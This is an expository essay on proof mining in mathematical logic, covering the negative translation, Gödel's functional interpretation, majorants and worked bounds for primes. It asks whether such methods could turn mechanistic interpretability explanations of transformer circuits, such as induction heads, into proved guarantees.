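# Proof Mining and Guarantees from Explanations of Neural Networks

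## Explanations of networks, proofs and guarantees

Proof mining is the branch of mathematical logic that analyses an existing proof to extract bounds or algorithms that the proof does not state. The proof usually shows that something exists, or that a sequence converges, without indicating how large the thing is or how long convergence takes. The logician Georg Kreisel pushed for this use of logic from the 1950s on, as Kohlenbach (2008) recounts in *Herbrand's theorem and extractive proof theory*. *Information Propagation and Contraction in Functional Interpretations* (2026) still describes much the same aim of obtaining explicit quantitative data from proofs that look nonconstructive.

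Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field than proof mining. Its researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained neural network compute. They usually end up with an informal account of what each component does and how other components use the result. Anyone who has to rely on the network would also like a number, such as a proved lower bound on how often it answers correctly. Researchers in both fields therefore start from an argument without numbers and want numbers. Whether the resemblance goes any deeper is an open question, and stating it properly requires some vocabulary from both fields.

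### Networks and attention

A neural network is a function made of many simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of numbers (the weights), adds some constants, and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The result goes to the next layer. These intermediate lists, called activations, depend on the input, but the weights are fixed after training. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, we don't know how the trained network does what it does, even though we can read every weight.

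In *Transformers*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It scores the current position against itself and each earlier position by multiplying the current query and that position's key entry by entry and adding up the results. The head then rescales the scores and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive shares that sum to one. Its output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these shares. If one position's share is close to one, the head in effect copies from that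 position, and researchers say that the head "attends to" it.

### What a mechanistic explanation is

A mechanistic explanation describes what the parts of a trained network compute and how together they produce its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that it should run step by step from cause to effect, without unexplained gaps, and be refutable by experiment.

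When a text mentions Vera Lindqvist, a person absent from the model's training data, and repeats "Vera" some lines later, language models tend to predict "Lindqvist" next. The standard explanation, treating each name as a single token, involves two attention heads in different layers. At every position, the earlier head attends to the previous position and copies its token, so the vector at "Lindqvist" now contains information about "Vera". At the second "Vera", the later head's query matches keys containing that information, so the head attends to "Lindqvist" and copies that token towards the output. A circuit is a part of a model that does some understandable computation, and Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists this pair of heads among the well-understood circuits. The later head is called an "induction head", and *Not All Attention Is Equal*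 (2026) credits Olsson and colleagues with discovering it in 2022.

The obvious way to check the explanation is to try inputs. If the pair of heads behaves as described on ten thousand independently drawn random passages, without exception, a failure rate above roughly three in ten thousand becomes hard to believe. Sampling is hard to beat for measuring average performance on text of the same kind, but it can miss rare failures, and it gives little evidence about other kinds of input or inputs chosen to cause trouble. Mueller (2026), in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, a university lecture, gives a small example. A program that sorts film reviews gets "The movie was great" and "I hated it" right, but it only matches keywords, with "great", "good" and "love" for positive, "bad", "worst" and "hate" for negative, and positive as the default. Such a program would label "not good at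 all" as positive.

The other common test is ablation. Researchers overwrite the activations of part of the network with zeros, average values or values from another input, and observe how the output changes. If the two heads produce the behaviour, it should survive when everything else is ablated and disappear when the heads are. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats such causal intervention as what separates mechanistic interpretability from merely looking at attention patterns. Ablation is better evidence than looking, but it can still mislead, as a toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows.

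The toy network has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Its output is 1 if an odd number of the components give 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Component | Gives |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ (each) |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 (each) |
| 6 | always 0 |

Components 2 and 3 cancel, and so do 4 and 5. The network therefore outputs x₂, which component 1 could compute alone. If component 2 is set to zero, nothing cancels component 3, and the output is wrong whenever x₁ is 1. An experimenter who ablated one component at a time would conclude that five of the six matter. Components 2 and 4 without the others also compute x₂, by a different route, so matching the network's outputs, even on every input, does not show which mechanism it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful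 only if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

If a network has only four possible inputs, one can at least run them all. For networks of realistic size, the checks cover a finite sample of inputs and replacement values. Hadad and colleagues report, from experiments on image classifiers, that even infinitesimal changes can break the agreement between a network and a circuit found by sampling. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) calls the field's standards of validity ad hoc.

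Most interpretability researchers do not seem much troubled by the lack of proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class interpretability as a natural science with an unusual subject matter, in which researchers know every weight exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly but are not mainly interested in proving theorems about networks. A guarantee, meaning a proved numerical bound on a network's behaviour, goes beyond what they normally try to deliver.

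### Proofs, and "for all x there exists y"

A proof is a finite chain of statements, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Unlike a test, a proof can establish a "for all" statement about infinitely many cases. Hadad and colleagues state their guarantees in this "for all" form. In one guarantee, they fix a region of inputs and a tolerance δ, hold everything outside the circuit at constant values, and require the circuit's output to differ from the full network's by at most δ for all inputs in the region. Testing can refute this claim by finding one input where the difference exceeds δ, but it can't establish the claim because the region contains infinitely many points.

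Many claims in mathematics have a longer pattern, "for all x there exists y". Continuity, which matters for networks, has this pattern. It says that for every tolerance ε there exists a distance δ such that moving the input by less than δ moves the output by less than ε. The y may depend on the x, as δ may depend on ε here. Reversing the order to "there exists y such that for all x" gives a much stronger claim, that a single δ works for every tolerance. When a statement of the original pattern is true, there is always a function that takes each x to a suitable y. The practical question is whether anyone can compute that function, or at least a bound on it.

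Sometimes the proof gives the y directly. For example, a proof that tripling a number is continuous can take δ to be ε/3, which leaves nothing to extract. Other proofs assume that no y exists and derive a contradiction. Kohlenbach gives a very short example, due to Ulrich Berger. It proves that for any function f from the natural numbers (including 0) to the natural numbers, there is an x for which f(f(x)+1) is different from x.

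Suppose there is no such x, so that f(f(x)+1) = x for every x. Then f never takes the same value twice, since if f(a) = f(b), then a = f(f(a)+1) = f(f(b)+1) = b. But setting x = f(0) in the equation gives f(f(f(0))+1) = f(0), so f takes the value f(0) both at 0 and at f(f(0))+1, which is not 0. This contradiction completes the proof without producing such an x.

Although this proof seems only to refute, Kohlenbach obtains from it three candidates for x, namely 0, f(0) and f(f(0))+1. At least one of them works for every f. Suppose they all fail. Failure at f(0) means that f has the same value at f(f(0))+1 as at 0. Given that, failure at f(f(0))+1 means that f(f(0)+1) equals f(f(0))+1. But failure at 0 means that f(f(0)+1) equals 0. f(f(0))+1 would then equal 0, which is impossible because no successor is 0. For example, when f is 0 everywhere, the candidates are 0, 0 and 1, and 1 works.

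### The argument in five premises

The explanation of a network might also be treated as an argument with bounds hidden in it, but no published work appears to apply proof mining to the explanation of a trained network. The closest papers address other questions. *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem* (2024) extracts bounds for a theorem behind convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent, and *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes* (2025) obtains explicit rates in more special cases, but both concern training algorithms rather than the networks they produce. *An excursion into Dialectica and Differentiation* (Barbarossa, 2024) relates one of the logicians' main extraction tools to reverse differentiation, which training programs use to compute their adjustments. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (Bryant, Woodcock and Foster, 2025) gives a constructive,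 machine-checked proof that networks can approximate a wide class of functions, a fact whose classical proofs are often nonconstructive. This result concerns what networks can express and does not involve a trained network.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove bounds on the models' accuracy at picking the largest of a few numbers. They did not use proof mining.

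The argument for a real connection is therefore a reconstruction, and nobody is on record as defending it in this form. It needs five premises:

1. The claims people want to make about networks have a logical form that allows the extraction of bounds.
2. One can restate the steps of a mechanistic explanation as inequalities with error terms.
3. Checking the resulting proof costs less than checking every input.
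4. The combined bound is not vacuous, meaning that it rules something out.
5. All this survives in large models.

If they all hold, then a good explanation of a network also provides most of what a guarantee needs, and the logicians' experience with hidden bounds should help supply the rest.

The logical form of a theorem limits what proof mining can extract, because some true statements have no computable bound. Kohlenbach's counterexample amounts to the statement that for every computer program there exists a number y such that the program either stops by step y or never stops. This is true, but if one could compute a bound on y from the program, one could run the program for that many steps and know whether it ever stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can decide in general. The problem arises because "never stops" adds a further "for all" after the "there exists". Claims about the accuracy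 of one fixed network on a finite list of inputs avoid this problem, since in principle one can run the network and count. This supports the premise but slightly weakens the comparison, since a claim that can be settled by counting has no hidden y for proof mining to find.

Restating steps as inequalities looks feasible for the two heads above. Suppose that the score of the correct position exceeds the score of each of the other n − 1 positions by at least m. The share of attention on those other positions is then at most (n − 1)e^(−m), which is about 4.5% for a thousand positions and a margin of 10. If no value vector is longer than B, the head's output differs from the vector it should copy by at most 2B times that share. The hard part is proving that the margin m holds on every relevant input, and the explanation in words does not mention a margin. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's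 maxim that we only ever interpret a network at some scale of precision, and a proof would have to include that scale.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token passages, too many to check every input to a language model. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes two extremes. A brute-force proof checks every input and gives the tightest possible bound, but it is enormously long. A trivial proof is short because its bound is vacuous, meaning it establishes only that accuracy is at least zero. An explanation is supposed to allow a proof that is shorter than brute force and gives a tighter bound than the trivial proof.

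The strength of the guarantee depends on how the error terms add up. A proof must assume that the errors of successive steps combine in the worst possible way, unless someone can show that they don't. In one case, Gross and colleagues found that the worst-case bound on an error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the resulting accuracy bound was trivial. Their transformers had one layer, while large language models have dozens, which gives errors more places to enter and more later steps that can magnify them.

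## Proof mining: getting numbers out of existing proofs

### From Hilbert's programme to Kreisel's question

Logicians built the tools of proof mining for a different purpose. From the nineteenth century on, mathematicians relied more and more on infinite sets and on proofs that something exists without showing how to find it. David Hilbert wanted to justify this practice. According to *Proof Mining* (Kohlenbach, 2016), he hoped to show that one can in principle eliminate such "ideal" principles from proofs of concrete, finitary statements. In particular, he wanted a proof by finitary means that the principles never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's 1931 theorem ruled out the programme in its narrow form, because no consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

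By then Hilbert's school was developing methods for rewriting a proof, step by step, into a more elementary one. Kreisel argued from the early 1950s that these methods could serve ordinary mathematics. He turned to proofs of "there exists" statements, because a consistency statement is a pure "for all" statement (no derivation ends in a contradiction) and leaves nothing to compute. He asked what we learn from proving a theorem by restricted means, beyond the fact that the theorem is true.

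One of Kreisel's first examples came from number theory. The formula li(n) approximates the number of primes up to n, and Littlewood had proved that the approximation switches between too high and too low infinitely often, without showing where. According to *Kreisel's 'shift of emphasis' and contemporary proof mining* (Kohlenbach, 2022), Kreisel explained systematically why one can still extract from Littlewood's proof a bound on the next switch after any given n.

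Kreisel mainly had number theory and algebra in mind. Kohlenbach, who started in the late 1980s, chose analysis, the study of limits and continuous functions, partly because a bound there is usually as good as an exact answer. If a distance δ is small enough for some purpose, every smaller distance is too, so a positive lower bound for δ is enough. In *Logical Metatheorems for Abstract Spaces Axiomatized in Positive Bounded Logic II*, Kohlenbach, Neri and Wei (2026) date the systematic programme from around 1990 and list fixed point theory, optimisation, differential equations and, more recently, probability among its fields.

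Hilbert's hope looks better in hindsight than one might expect from Gödel's theorem. All but two of the bounds that Kohlenbach had helped extract from proofs in analysis were at most primitive recursive. Such bounds can still be enormous, but a program can compute them using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop starts.

### One theorem, three bounds

The theorem that there are infinitely many primes has many proofs, and some are short enough to mine in full. The theorem has the form "for all n there exists a prime beyond the first n", and the goal is to extract a bound on the nth prime, p_n (where p_1 = 2).

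Euclid's proof multiplies the first n primes and adds 1. The result leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of them, so all its prime factors are new. Elkies points out in *Elementary approaches I* that the proof is readily framed as a construction, though textbooks often present it as a proof by contradiction. The next prime is at most p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n + 1. For the first six primes this bound is 30,031, which is 59 × 509, while the seventh prime is 17.

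Induction also gives a bound that does not depend on the earlier primes, namely p_n ≤ 2^(2^(n−1)). It holds for n = 1 because p_1 = 2. If it holds for the first n primes, their product is at most 2^(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1)), which equals 2^(2^n − 1). Adding 1 at most doubles the product, so p_(n+1) ≤ 2^(2^n).

Euler's proof of 1737 works differently. Conrad's *The Infinitude of the Primes* presents it by taking the series 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 1/p), for each prime p and multiplying all these series together. Because every whole number factors into primes in exactly one way, the product contains each fraction 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … exactly once. If there were only finitely many primes, the product would be finite, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows beyond every limit, which is a contradiction.

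This argument gives no bound as it stands, because it combines two facts that involve no specific numbers, that a certain sum grows without limit and that a product of finitely many factors is finite. To mine it, one stops at a finite N and replaces both facts with inequalities. Conrad shows that for N ≥ 2, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is less than the product of 1/(1 − 1/p) over the primes p up to N.

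Comparing the sum with the area under the curve 1/t shows that it exceeds ln(N + 1). The kth prime is at least k + 1, so its factor in the product is at most (k + 1)/k. If there are m primes up to N, the product is at most 2/1 × 3/2 × … × (m + 1)/m, which cancels to m + 1, so ln(N + 1) < m + 1. If N = p_n − 1, then m = n − 1, so ln p_n < n, or p_n < e^n. (For n = 1 the claim is that 2 < e.) Firsching and Stephan formalise a proof of this kind in *Infinite primes via log(x)* and remark that Euler's own handling of divergent sums does not meet modern standards of rigour.

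Bogomolny's *Infinitude of Primes* gives a third proof, a counting argument. Every positive integer up to x is a perfect square times a product of distinct primes. There are at most √x such squares and, if there are m primes up to x, at most 2^m such products. So x ≤ 2^m × √x, and setting x = p_n, which makes m = n, gives p_n ≤ 4^n.

| n | nth prime | Euclid: 2^(2^(n−1)) | Euler: e^n | Counting: 4^n |
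|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 16 | about 20 | 64 |
| 5 | 11 | 65,536 | about 148 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 29 | about 10^154 | about 22,026 | 1,048,576 |

Euclid's bound is the best of the three for the first three primes, but after that it is far too large to be useful. None of the three is close to the actual growth of p_n, which is roughly n ln n.

All three arguments prove the same theorem but give different bounds, so the bound comes from the proof rather than the theorem. Someone who knew only that the theorem is true could still find the next prime by testing one number after another, because the search must end. But without a bound from one of the proofs, they could not say in advance how long the search might take.

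Some proofs give numbers only when combined with extra information. The product of 1/(1 − 1/p²) over all primes p is π²/6. If there were finitely many primes, this product would be a fraction, but π²/6 is irrational, so there must be infinitely many. Irrationality alone gives no bound, but Burt, Donow and colleagues (2014), in *Irrationality Measure and Lower Bounds for π(x)*, obtained explicit lower bounds on the number of primes up to x from the irrationality measure of π²/6, which limits how closely fractions with a given denominator can approach it. Stopping the product after finitely many primes gives a fraction, and if the remaining primes were too rare, this fraction would be closer to π²/6 than the irrationality measure allows.

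### Results that mathematicians wanted

The example about primes is only an exercise, since much better bounds on p_n have long been known. For Roth's theorem, the analysis improved on the bounds number theorists already had.

Every irrational number α has infinitely many fractions p/q that lie within 1/q² of it. Roth proved in 1955 that if α is algebraic, meaning a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients (the cube root of 2, for instance), then raising the exponent from 2 to 2 + ε leaves only finitely many such fractions, however small ε is. Luckhardt analysed a proof of this theorem by Esnault and Viehweg and published a bound in the 1980s. As Kohlenbach reports it, the number of denominators q with such a fraction in lowest terms is less than

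(7/3) ε^(−1) log N_α + 6000 ε^(−5) (log d)² log(50 ε^(−2) log d).

Here d is the degree of α, and N_α depends on the size of α and on its height, a measure of the complexity of its polynomial. This bound is polynomial in 1/ε, whereas earlier bounds were exponential. Halving ε multiplies the second term by a little over 32. Bombieri and van der Poorten independently reached a similar bound in 1988 without using logic.

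Luckhardt's result bounds the number of exceptional fractions but not the size of their denominators. This is because the theorem has the form "there exists a limit such that all larger q fail", with a "for all" after the "there exists". As in Berger's example with the three candidates, the analysis gives a finite list of candidates for the limit, but here a later candidate may depend on the counterexamples to earlier ones. A proposed limit may therefore be wrong, and so may its corrections, but only a fixed number of times. Together with a bound on how fast the candidates grow, this gives a bound on the number of exceptional fractions.

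Chebyshev approximation is closer to everyday computing. Given a continuous function f on the interval from 0 to 1, the task is to find the polynomial of at most a given degree whose largest distance from f is as small as possible. A theorem says that exactly one polynomial is best, but it only covers polynomials that reach the least possible error exactly, and a computer usually finds polynomials that nearly reach it.

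Kohlenbach and Oliva explain in *Proof Mining* that the missing piece is a modulus of uniqueness, a function Φ such that any two polynomials whose errors are within Φ(f, ε) of the least possible error are less than ε apart. For constants, the polynomials of degree 0, Φ can be worked out directly. The best constant lies halfway between the smallest and largest values of f, and moving away from it raises the error by the same amount, so Φ(f, ε) = ε/2 works for every f. Finding Φ is much harder for higher degrees. In a 1990 doctoral thesis, Kohlenbach extracted such moduli from uniqueness proofs that did not state any.

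The modulus can show that a computed polynomial is close to the best one, even when nobody knows the best one. If the computed polynomial's error is within Φ(f, ε) of the minimum, the polynomial is within ε of the best one. This works only because Φ does not depend on either polynomial. The modulus also limits how much the best polynomial can change when f does. If g differs from f by less than half of Φ(f, ε), then the error of g's best polynomial, measured against f, is within Φ(f, ε) of the minimum for f, so that polynomial is within ε of the best one for f.

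### What a logical metatheorem promises

An analyst can use a logical metatheorem, which is a theorem about proofs, to check that a proof will yield a bound before spending months on it. One metatheorem in Kohlenbach and Oliva covers proofs that use the usual axioms of arithmetic, ordinary logic including proof by contradiction, a weak choice principle, and the principle that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 attains its minimum. Suppose such a proof establishes that "for all x and all y in K there exists a natural number z such that B(x, y, z)". Here K is a compact space, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, and B must not contain a further "for all". Then one can extract from the proof a computable bound Φ(x) such that, for every y in K, some z no larger than Φ(x) satisfies B(x, y, z).

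The minimum principle is a surprising item on the list, since no general method computes a point where a continuous function attains its minimum. But a proof of a statement with the right form only needs a point where the function comes within 2^(−n) of its minimum, for a suitable n, and searching a fine grid will find one.

The bound Φ(x) does not depend on y, so logicians call it uniform in y. A uniform bound does not always exist. For example, for every y greater than 0 and at most 1, there is a whole number n with n × y ≥ 1, but no single n works for all of them, because y can be arbitrarily small. This range is not compact because it lacks the endpoint 0. In a compact space, finitely many points are enough to approximate every point to any chosen precision. A computation of z from y uses y only to some finite precision, so one would expect finitely many cases to cover the whole space.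 The largest answer among them would then be a bound for every y. The metatheorem provides a computable bound of this kind.

Kohlenbach and Oliva illustrate uniformity with a theorem of Edelstein. If f maps a compact space K to itself and strictly shortens the distance between any two different points, then repeatedly applying f from any starting point converges to f's only fixed point. This assumption doesn't specify how much f shortens a distance, so the analysis requires a modulus η such that f brings any two points more than ε apart closer together by more than η(ε).

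The proof then goes through with numbers. Let D be the largest distance in K.

1. As long as one application of f moves the current point by more than ε, the next application moves it by a distance that is smaller by more than η(ε). After (D − ε)/η(ε) + 1 steps, f therefore moves the point by less than ε.
2. If f moves each of two points by less than η(ε)/2, they are at most ε apart. Otherwise f would bring them closer by more than η(ε), and the two small moves could not make up the difference.
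3. Apply the first step with η(ε)/2 in place of ε, and compare the current point with the fixed point, which f does not move at all. After (D − η(ε)/2)/η(η(ε)/2) + 1 steps, the current point is within ε of the fixed point.

This bound depends on f only through η and doesn't depend on the starting point, so it has to cover the worst case. For the map that halves every number between 0 and 1, one can take η(ε) = ε/2, and for ε = 0.01 the bound is 799 steps, although 7 are enough. Kohlenbach and Oliva mention that one can measure the shortening as a ratio instead of a difference. The same argument then gives 10 steps. So even for a fixed proof, the size of the bound depends a lot on the form in which the analyst asks for the missing information.

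Later metatheorems do not require compactness. Kohlenbach applied one to a theorem of Ishikawa about iterating a map f that never increases distances. Each step moves part of the way from the current point x to f(x), and Ishikawa proved that the distance between x and f(x) tends to 0 if the iterates stay within a bounded region. The extracted rate of convergence depends on the step sizes, the desired precision and bounds on a few distances, but on nothing else about the space, the map or the starting point. The analysis also showed that the iterates need not stay bounded, as long as their distance from the starting point grows more slowly than the number of steps. Growth in proportion to the number of steps is too fast to guarantee the result.

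In July 2026, Kohlenbach and colleagues extended the approach to proofs that use ultraproducts, which are infinite structures built from infinitely many smaller ones. Conant had used ultraproducts to prove that any subset of a finite group that avoids a certain ordering pattern of length k nearly coincides with a union of shifted copies of a subgroup. The number of shifted copies needed to fill the group has a limit that depends only on k and the permitted error. The ultraproduct argument shows that this limit exists but doesn't give a value for it. Kohlenbach and colleagues worked out explicit bounds for a more general version of the theorem.

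### What the analyst does

A metatheorem guarantees a bound, but someone still has to extract it. A computer could in principle do this from a completely formal proof, but people mostly work by hand because, as Kohlenbach and Oliva explain, writing out an ordinary proof in full formal detail is very tedious. They formalise only the relevant parts, far enough to be sure that the rest could be formalised too, and can then take shortcuts that a mechanical procedure would miss. Much of the work is deciding what the quantitative version of a statement should be. This is not obvious, and in Kohlenbach's experience of collaborating with mathematicians in analysis, they can get stuck on it early without guidance from logic.

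*Quantitative Sub-Ballisticity of Self-Avoiding Walk on Z^d* (Arikök, Panagiotis and colleagues, October 2026) shows this work in some detail. Self-avoiding walks, which first arose as a model of polymer chains, move between neighbouring points of a grid and never visit a point twice. Duminil-Copin and Hammond had proved that they do not typically escape at a constant speed. More precisely, for every speed v > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that, for all large n, the proportion of n-step walks that reach distance vn is at most e^(−εn). The 2026 paper extracted a value for ε from their proof, which does not give one.

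The main difficulty was a proof by contradiction that certain short walks, called irreducible bridges, have infinite average length. These walks can be chained into longer ones. In the version that Arikök and colleagues use, one assumes that the average is finite and considers an endless chain of these walks, chosen at random. The probability that the chain stays inside a certain cone must then be positive by one argument and zero by another.

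To get a number, they replaced the assumption with a finite one. They counted only pieces up to some length h, treated longer pieces as having length 0, and supposed that the average is at most v. If h is large enough, two estimates follow. The probability that a chain of n pieces stays in the cone is at least some f(v), which does not depend on n. And for every δ > 0, there is a number of pieces for which this probability is below δ. If δ = f(v), the two estimates contradict each other for a chain with that number of pieces. So the average exceeds v whenever h is large enough for both estimates, and they could compute how large that is, which is double exponential in v. The proof is still by contradiction, but it gives a number because the assumption it refutes is about a particular h.

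The original proof uses the law of large numbers. An earlier version of their proof kept a finite form of that law, which gave a tower of exponentials as the bound. They then replaced the law with an argument that uses reflections, which lowered the bound to the double exponential.

The final result is that an n-step walk very probably stays within a distance of n/exp(c log* n), for some constant c > 0. The function log* n counts how many times one has to take the logarithm of n before the result is at most 1. Even for n = 10^80, log* n is only 4, so the improvement over the trivial distance n hardly grows at any realistic length. On the hexagonal lattice, which has special properties, mathematicians already had a bound of n/log n, and a collection of results that OpenAI released in October 2026 lists a bound of roughly n^(3/4), which Arikök and colleagues mention but do not vouch for. For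 the ordinary grid, Arikök and colleagues have the first explicit improvement on Duminil-Copin and Hammond's result.

They say that logic helped them split up the old proof and find the quantitative form of each part, so that the parts would fit together again, but that finding the actual functions took new ideas from probability and geometry. Apart from one section on the connection with logic, the paper reads as ordinary mathematics.

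The analyst can also skip the proofs of some statements. A true statement of the pure "for all" kind contributes no hidden number, so its proof does not matter for the extraction, and the analyst can add the statement to the axioms. Kreisel, whom Kohlenbach quotes, compared this to a physicist who ignores the spectral lines in a planet's light when determining its motion. The logicians do not discuss networks in this connection, so the application here is an inference. In the explanation of the two attention heads, the hard part was to prove that on every relevant input, the score of the correct position exceeds the others by at least m. For a given m, that is a pure "for all" statement, so proof mining would let an analyst assume it but would not help to prove it.

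## How a bound is computed from a proof

To extract a bound, the analyst applies two translations to a proof. The negative translation turns a classical proof into a constructive one. Gödel's functional interpretation then turns the constructive proof into functions that compute what was proved to exist. A theorem with a very short proof illustrates both translations: for every function h from the natural numbers to the natural numbers, there is an x with h(x) ≤ h(2x + 1).

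The proof starts from the fact that h has a least value, because every nonempty set of natural numbers has a least element. The function h takes this value at some x, so h(2x + 1) can't be smaller than h(x).

This proof gives no way to find x. If we evaluate h at one number after another, we can never be sure that we have seen its least value, unless that value is 0, because a later value may be smaller. But the theorem requires much less than a least value, and the extraction shows how much less.

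### The negative translation

In constructive logic, a proof of "A or B" must show which one is true, and a proof of "there exists an x" must provide such an x. Classical logic adds the principle of excluded middle, which allows us to assert "A or not A" without knowing which is true. Mathematicians use this principle all the time (Powell, 2022), but constructive arithmetic excludes it.

Ferreira, in *Proof Interpretations and Majorizability*, sets out the negative translation in the form due to Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen. Equations between numbers stay as they are, and so do "and", "if … then" and "for all". Only two phrases change:

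- "A or B" becomes "A and B are not both false".
- "There exists an x with A(x)" becomes "it is not the case that A(x) is false for every x".

The translation turns excluded middle, "A or not-A", into "A and not-A are not both false". This has an easy constructive proof, because if A is false, then not-A is true. Gödel and Gentzen showed that whenever a statement has a classical proof, its translation has a constructive one.

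The disadvantage is that a translated "there exists" no longer provides an example. Ferreira points out that realizability, another family of methods for extracting programs from proofs, gets no computational information from such statements. The functional interpretation does get some, because it is compatible with Markov's principle. By this principle, if one can check a property for each number, and the property isn't false for every number, then some number has it. Intuitively, one can test the numbers in turn until one passes.

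Anyone can check whether h(x) ≤ h(2x + 1) for a given x, so the translation preserves the full content of the theorem. But it weakens the lemma that h has a least value. In full, the lemma is "there exists an x such that for all y, h(x) ≤ h(y)", and no finite check can confirm the inequality for all y.

### Gödel's functional interpretation

Gödel published the functional interpretation, also called the Dialectica interpretation, in the journal *Dialectica* in 1958. It gives every statement A the form "there exists an x such that for all y, A_D(x, y)", where one can check A_D by computation. Here x is a witness for A, and y is a challenge, an attempt to refute the witness. Both may be numbers, functions, or functions that take other functions as input. For the lemma, a witness is a point x where h is supposed to be least, and a challenge is another point y where h might be smaller.

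Most of the clauses are what one would expect. A witness for "A and B" is a witness for each, and a witness for "for all z, A(z)" is a function that takes each z to a witness for A(z). The clause for "if A then B" is the characteristic one. It requires two functions, F and G, such that for all x and w:

A_D(x, G(x, w)) → B_D(F(x), w)

F turns a witness x for A into a witness F(x) for B. Given a challenge w to F(x), G produces a challenge G(x, w) to x. If x survives G(x, w), then F(x) must survive w.

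The assumption A provides an x that works for every challenge, but for a particular w, the implication needs x to work for only one. G therefore records how much of the assumption the proof uses, and the bound is computed from G.

Ferreira retells how Gödel motivated the clause. If the step from a witness for A to a witness for B follows a rule of computation, some function F carries it out. We must then show that if x survives all challenges, so does F(x). Gödel took the contrapositive, by which a challenge w that defeats F(x) must lead to a challenge that defeats x. If a rule of computation finds that second challenge, the rule is G. Since we can check whether A_D and B_D hold, we can take the contrapositive again, which gives the clause. Several of these steps aren't constructively valid, but the definition still works. By the soundness theorem, any constructive proof in arithmetic yields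 a witness for the statement it proves, together with a proof that the witness survives every challenge.

The witnesses are programs in a small language called System T. Its loops are as restricted as those for primitive recursive bounds, but its programs can also take other programs as input.

The lemma about h requires the clause for "not A", which is short for "if A then a contradiction". A contradiction has no witnesses or challenges, so F disappears and only G remains. A witness for "h has no least value" is a function c that maps every x to a point c(x) where h is smaller. The translated lemma is the statement that no such c exists. Its witness is a method that takes any proposed c and finds an x where h(c(x)) is not smaller than h(x).

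One such method starts with x = 0 and replaces x by c(x) as long as h(c(x)) is smaller than h(x). Each round lowers h(x) by at least 1, so there are at most h(0) rounds. Barbarossa and Powell (2026), in *On the Algorithmic Structure of Dialectica Realisers*, derive a loop of this kind for a more general minimum principle and relate it to the idea that programs extracted from classical proofs learn by trial and error.

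The rest of the proof shows that the lemma implies the theorem. For this implication, F leaves x unchanged and G returns the challenge 2x + 1, because the proof compares h with its least value only at that point. So the only c needed is c(x) = 2x + 1. The extracted program tries 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on, reaching 2^k − 1 after k rounds.

Suppose that h(0) = 3, h(1) = 2 and h(3) = 2. The program moves from 0 to 1 because h(1) is smaller than h(0), and it stops there because h(3) is not smaller than h(1). The theorem doesn't require h to take its least value at x, so 1 is still a suitable x even if h(100) = 0. Since there are at most h(0) rounds, every h has a suitable x no larger than 2^h(0) − 1, which is 7 in this case.

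### Why majorants are enough

The program has to evaluate h repeatedly to find the exact x, but the bound 2^h(0) − 1 depends only on h(0). Kohlenbach's monotone functional interpretation extracts such bounds without first finding the exact witnesses. It replaces each witness with a majorant, a notion that goes back to the logician William Howard.

A majorant of a number is any number at least as large. A majorant of a function f from numbers to numbers is a function f* that never decreases and is at least as large as f at every input. Every such f has a majorant, because f*(n) can be the largest of f(0), …, f(n). If f starts with 5, 0, 9, 1, this f* starts with 5, 5, 9, 9. If a function takes functions as input, its majorant must turn any majorant of the input into a majorant of the output.

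Because f* never decreases, f(n) ≤ f*(m) whenever n ≤ m, so a bound on n gives a bound on f(n). In Berger's example, at least one of the candidates 0, f(0) and f(f(0)) + 1 works, and all three are at most f*(f*(0)) + 1. If f never exceeds 10, f* can be 10 everywhere, so some x up to 11 works. This bound is the same for every such f, and computing it doesn't require knowing which candidate works.

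Majorants also help when a proof uses the same assumption twice. This produces two challenges, y₁ and y₂, to one witness x, but G can return only one. Gödel's version checks whether y₁ defeats x and returns y₁ if it does and y₂ otherwise. Ferreira notes that one could equally well check y₂ first. With majorants, the larger of the two bounds covers both challenges, so no choice is needed. The proof that the bound is correct still relies on the case distinction, but the analyst can ignore it when computing the bound.

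The greatest advantage is that some principles with no computable witness have a trivial majorant. Ferreira's example is the "lesser limited principle of omniscience". In terms of programs, the principle is that if at most one of two programs ever stops, then at least one of them runs forever. A witness would identify one that runs forever, with 0 for the first program and 1 for the second. For some infinite lists of such pairs, no algorithm answers correctly for every pair, so the principle has no exact functional interpretation. But the answer is always 0 or 1, so 1 is a majorant.

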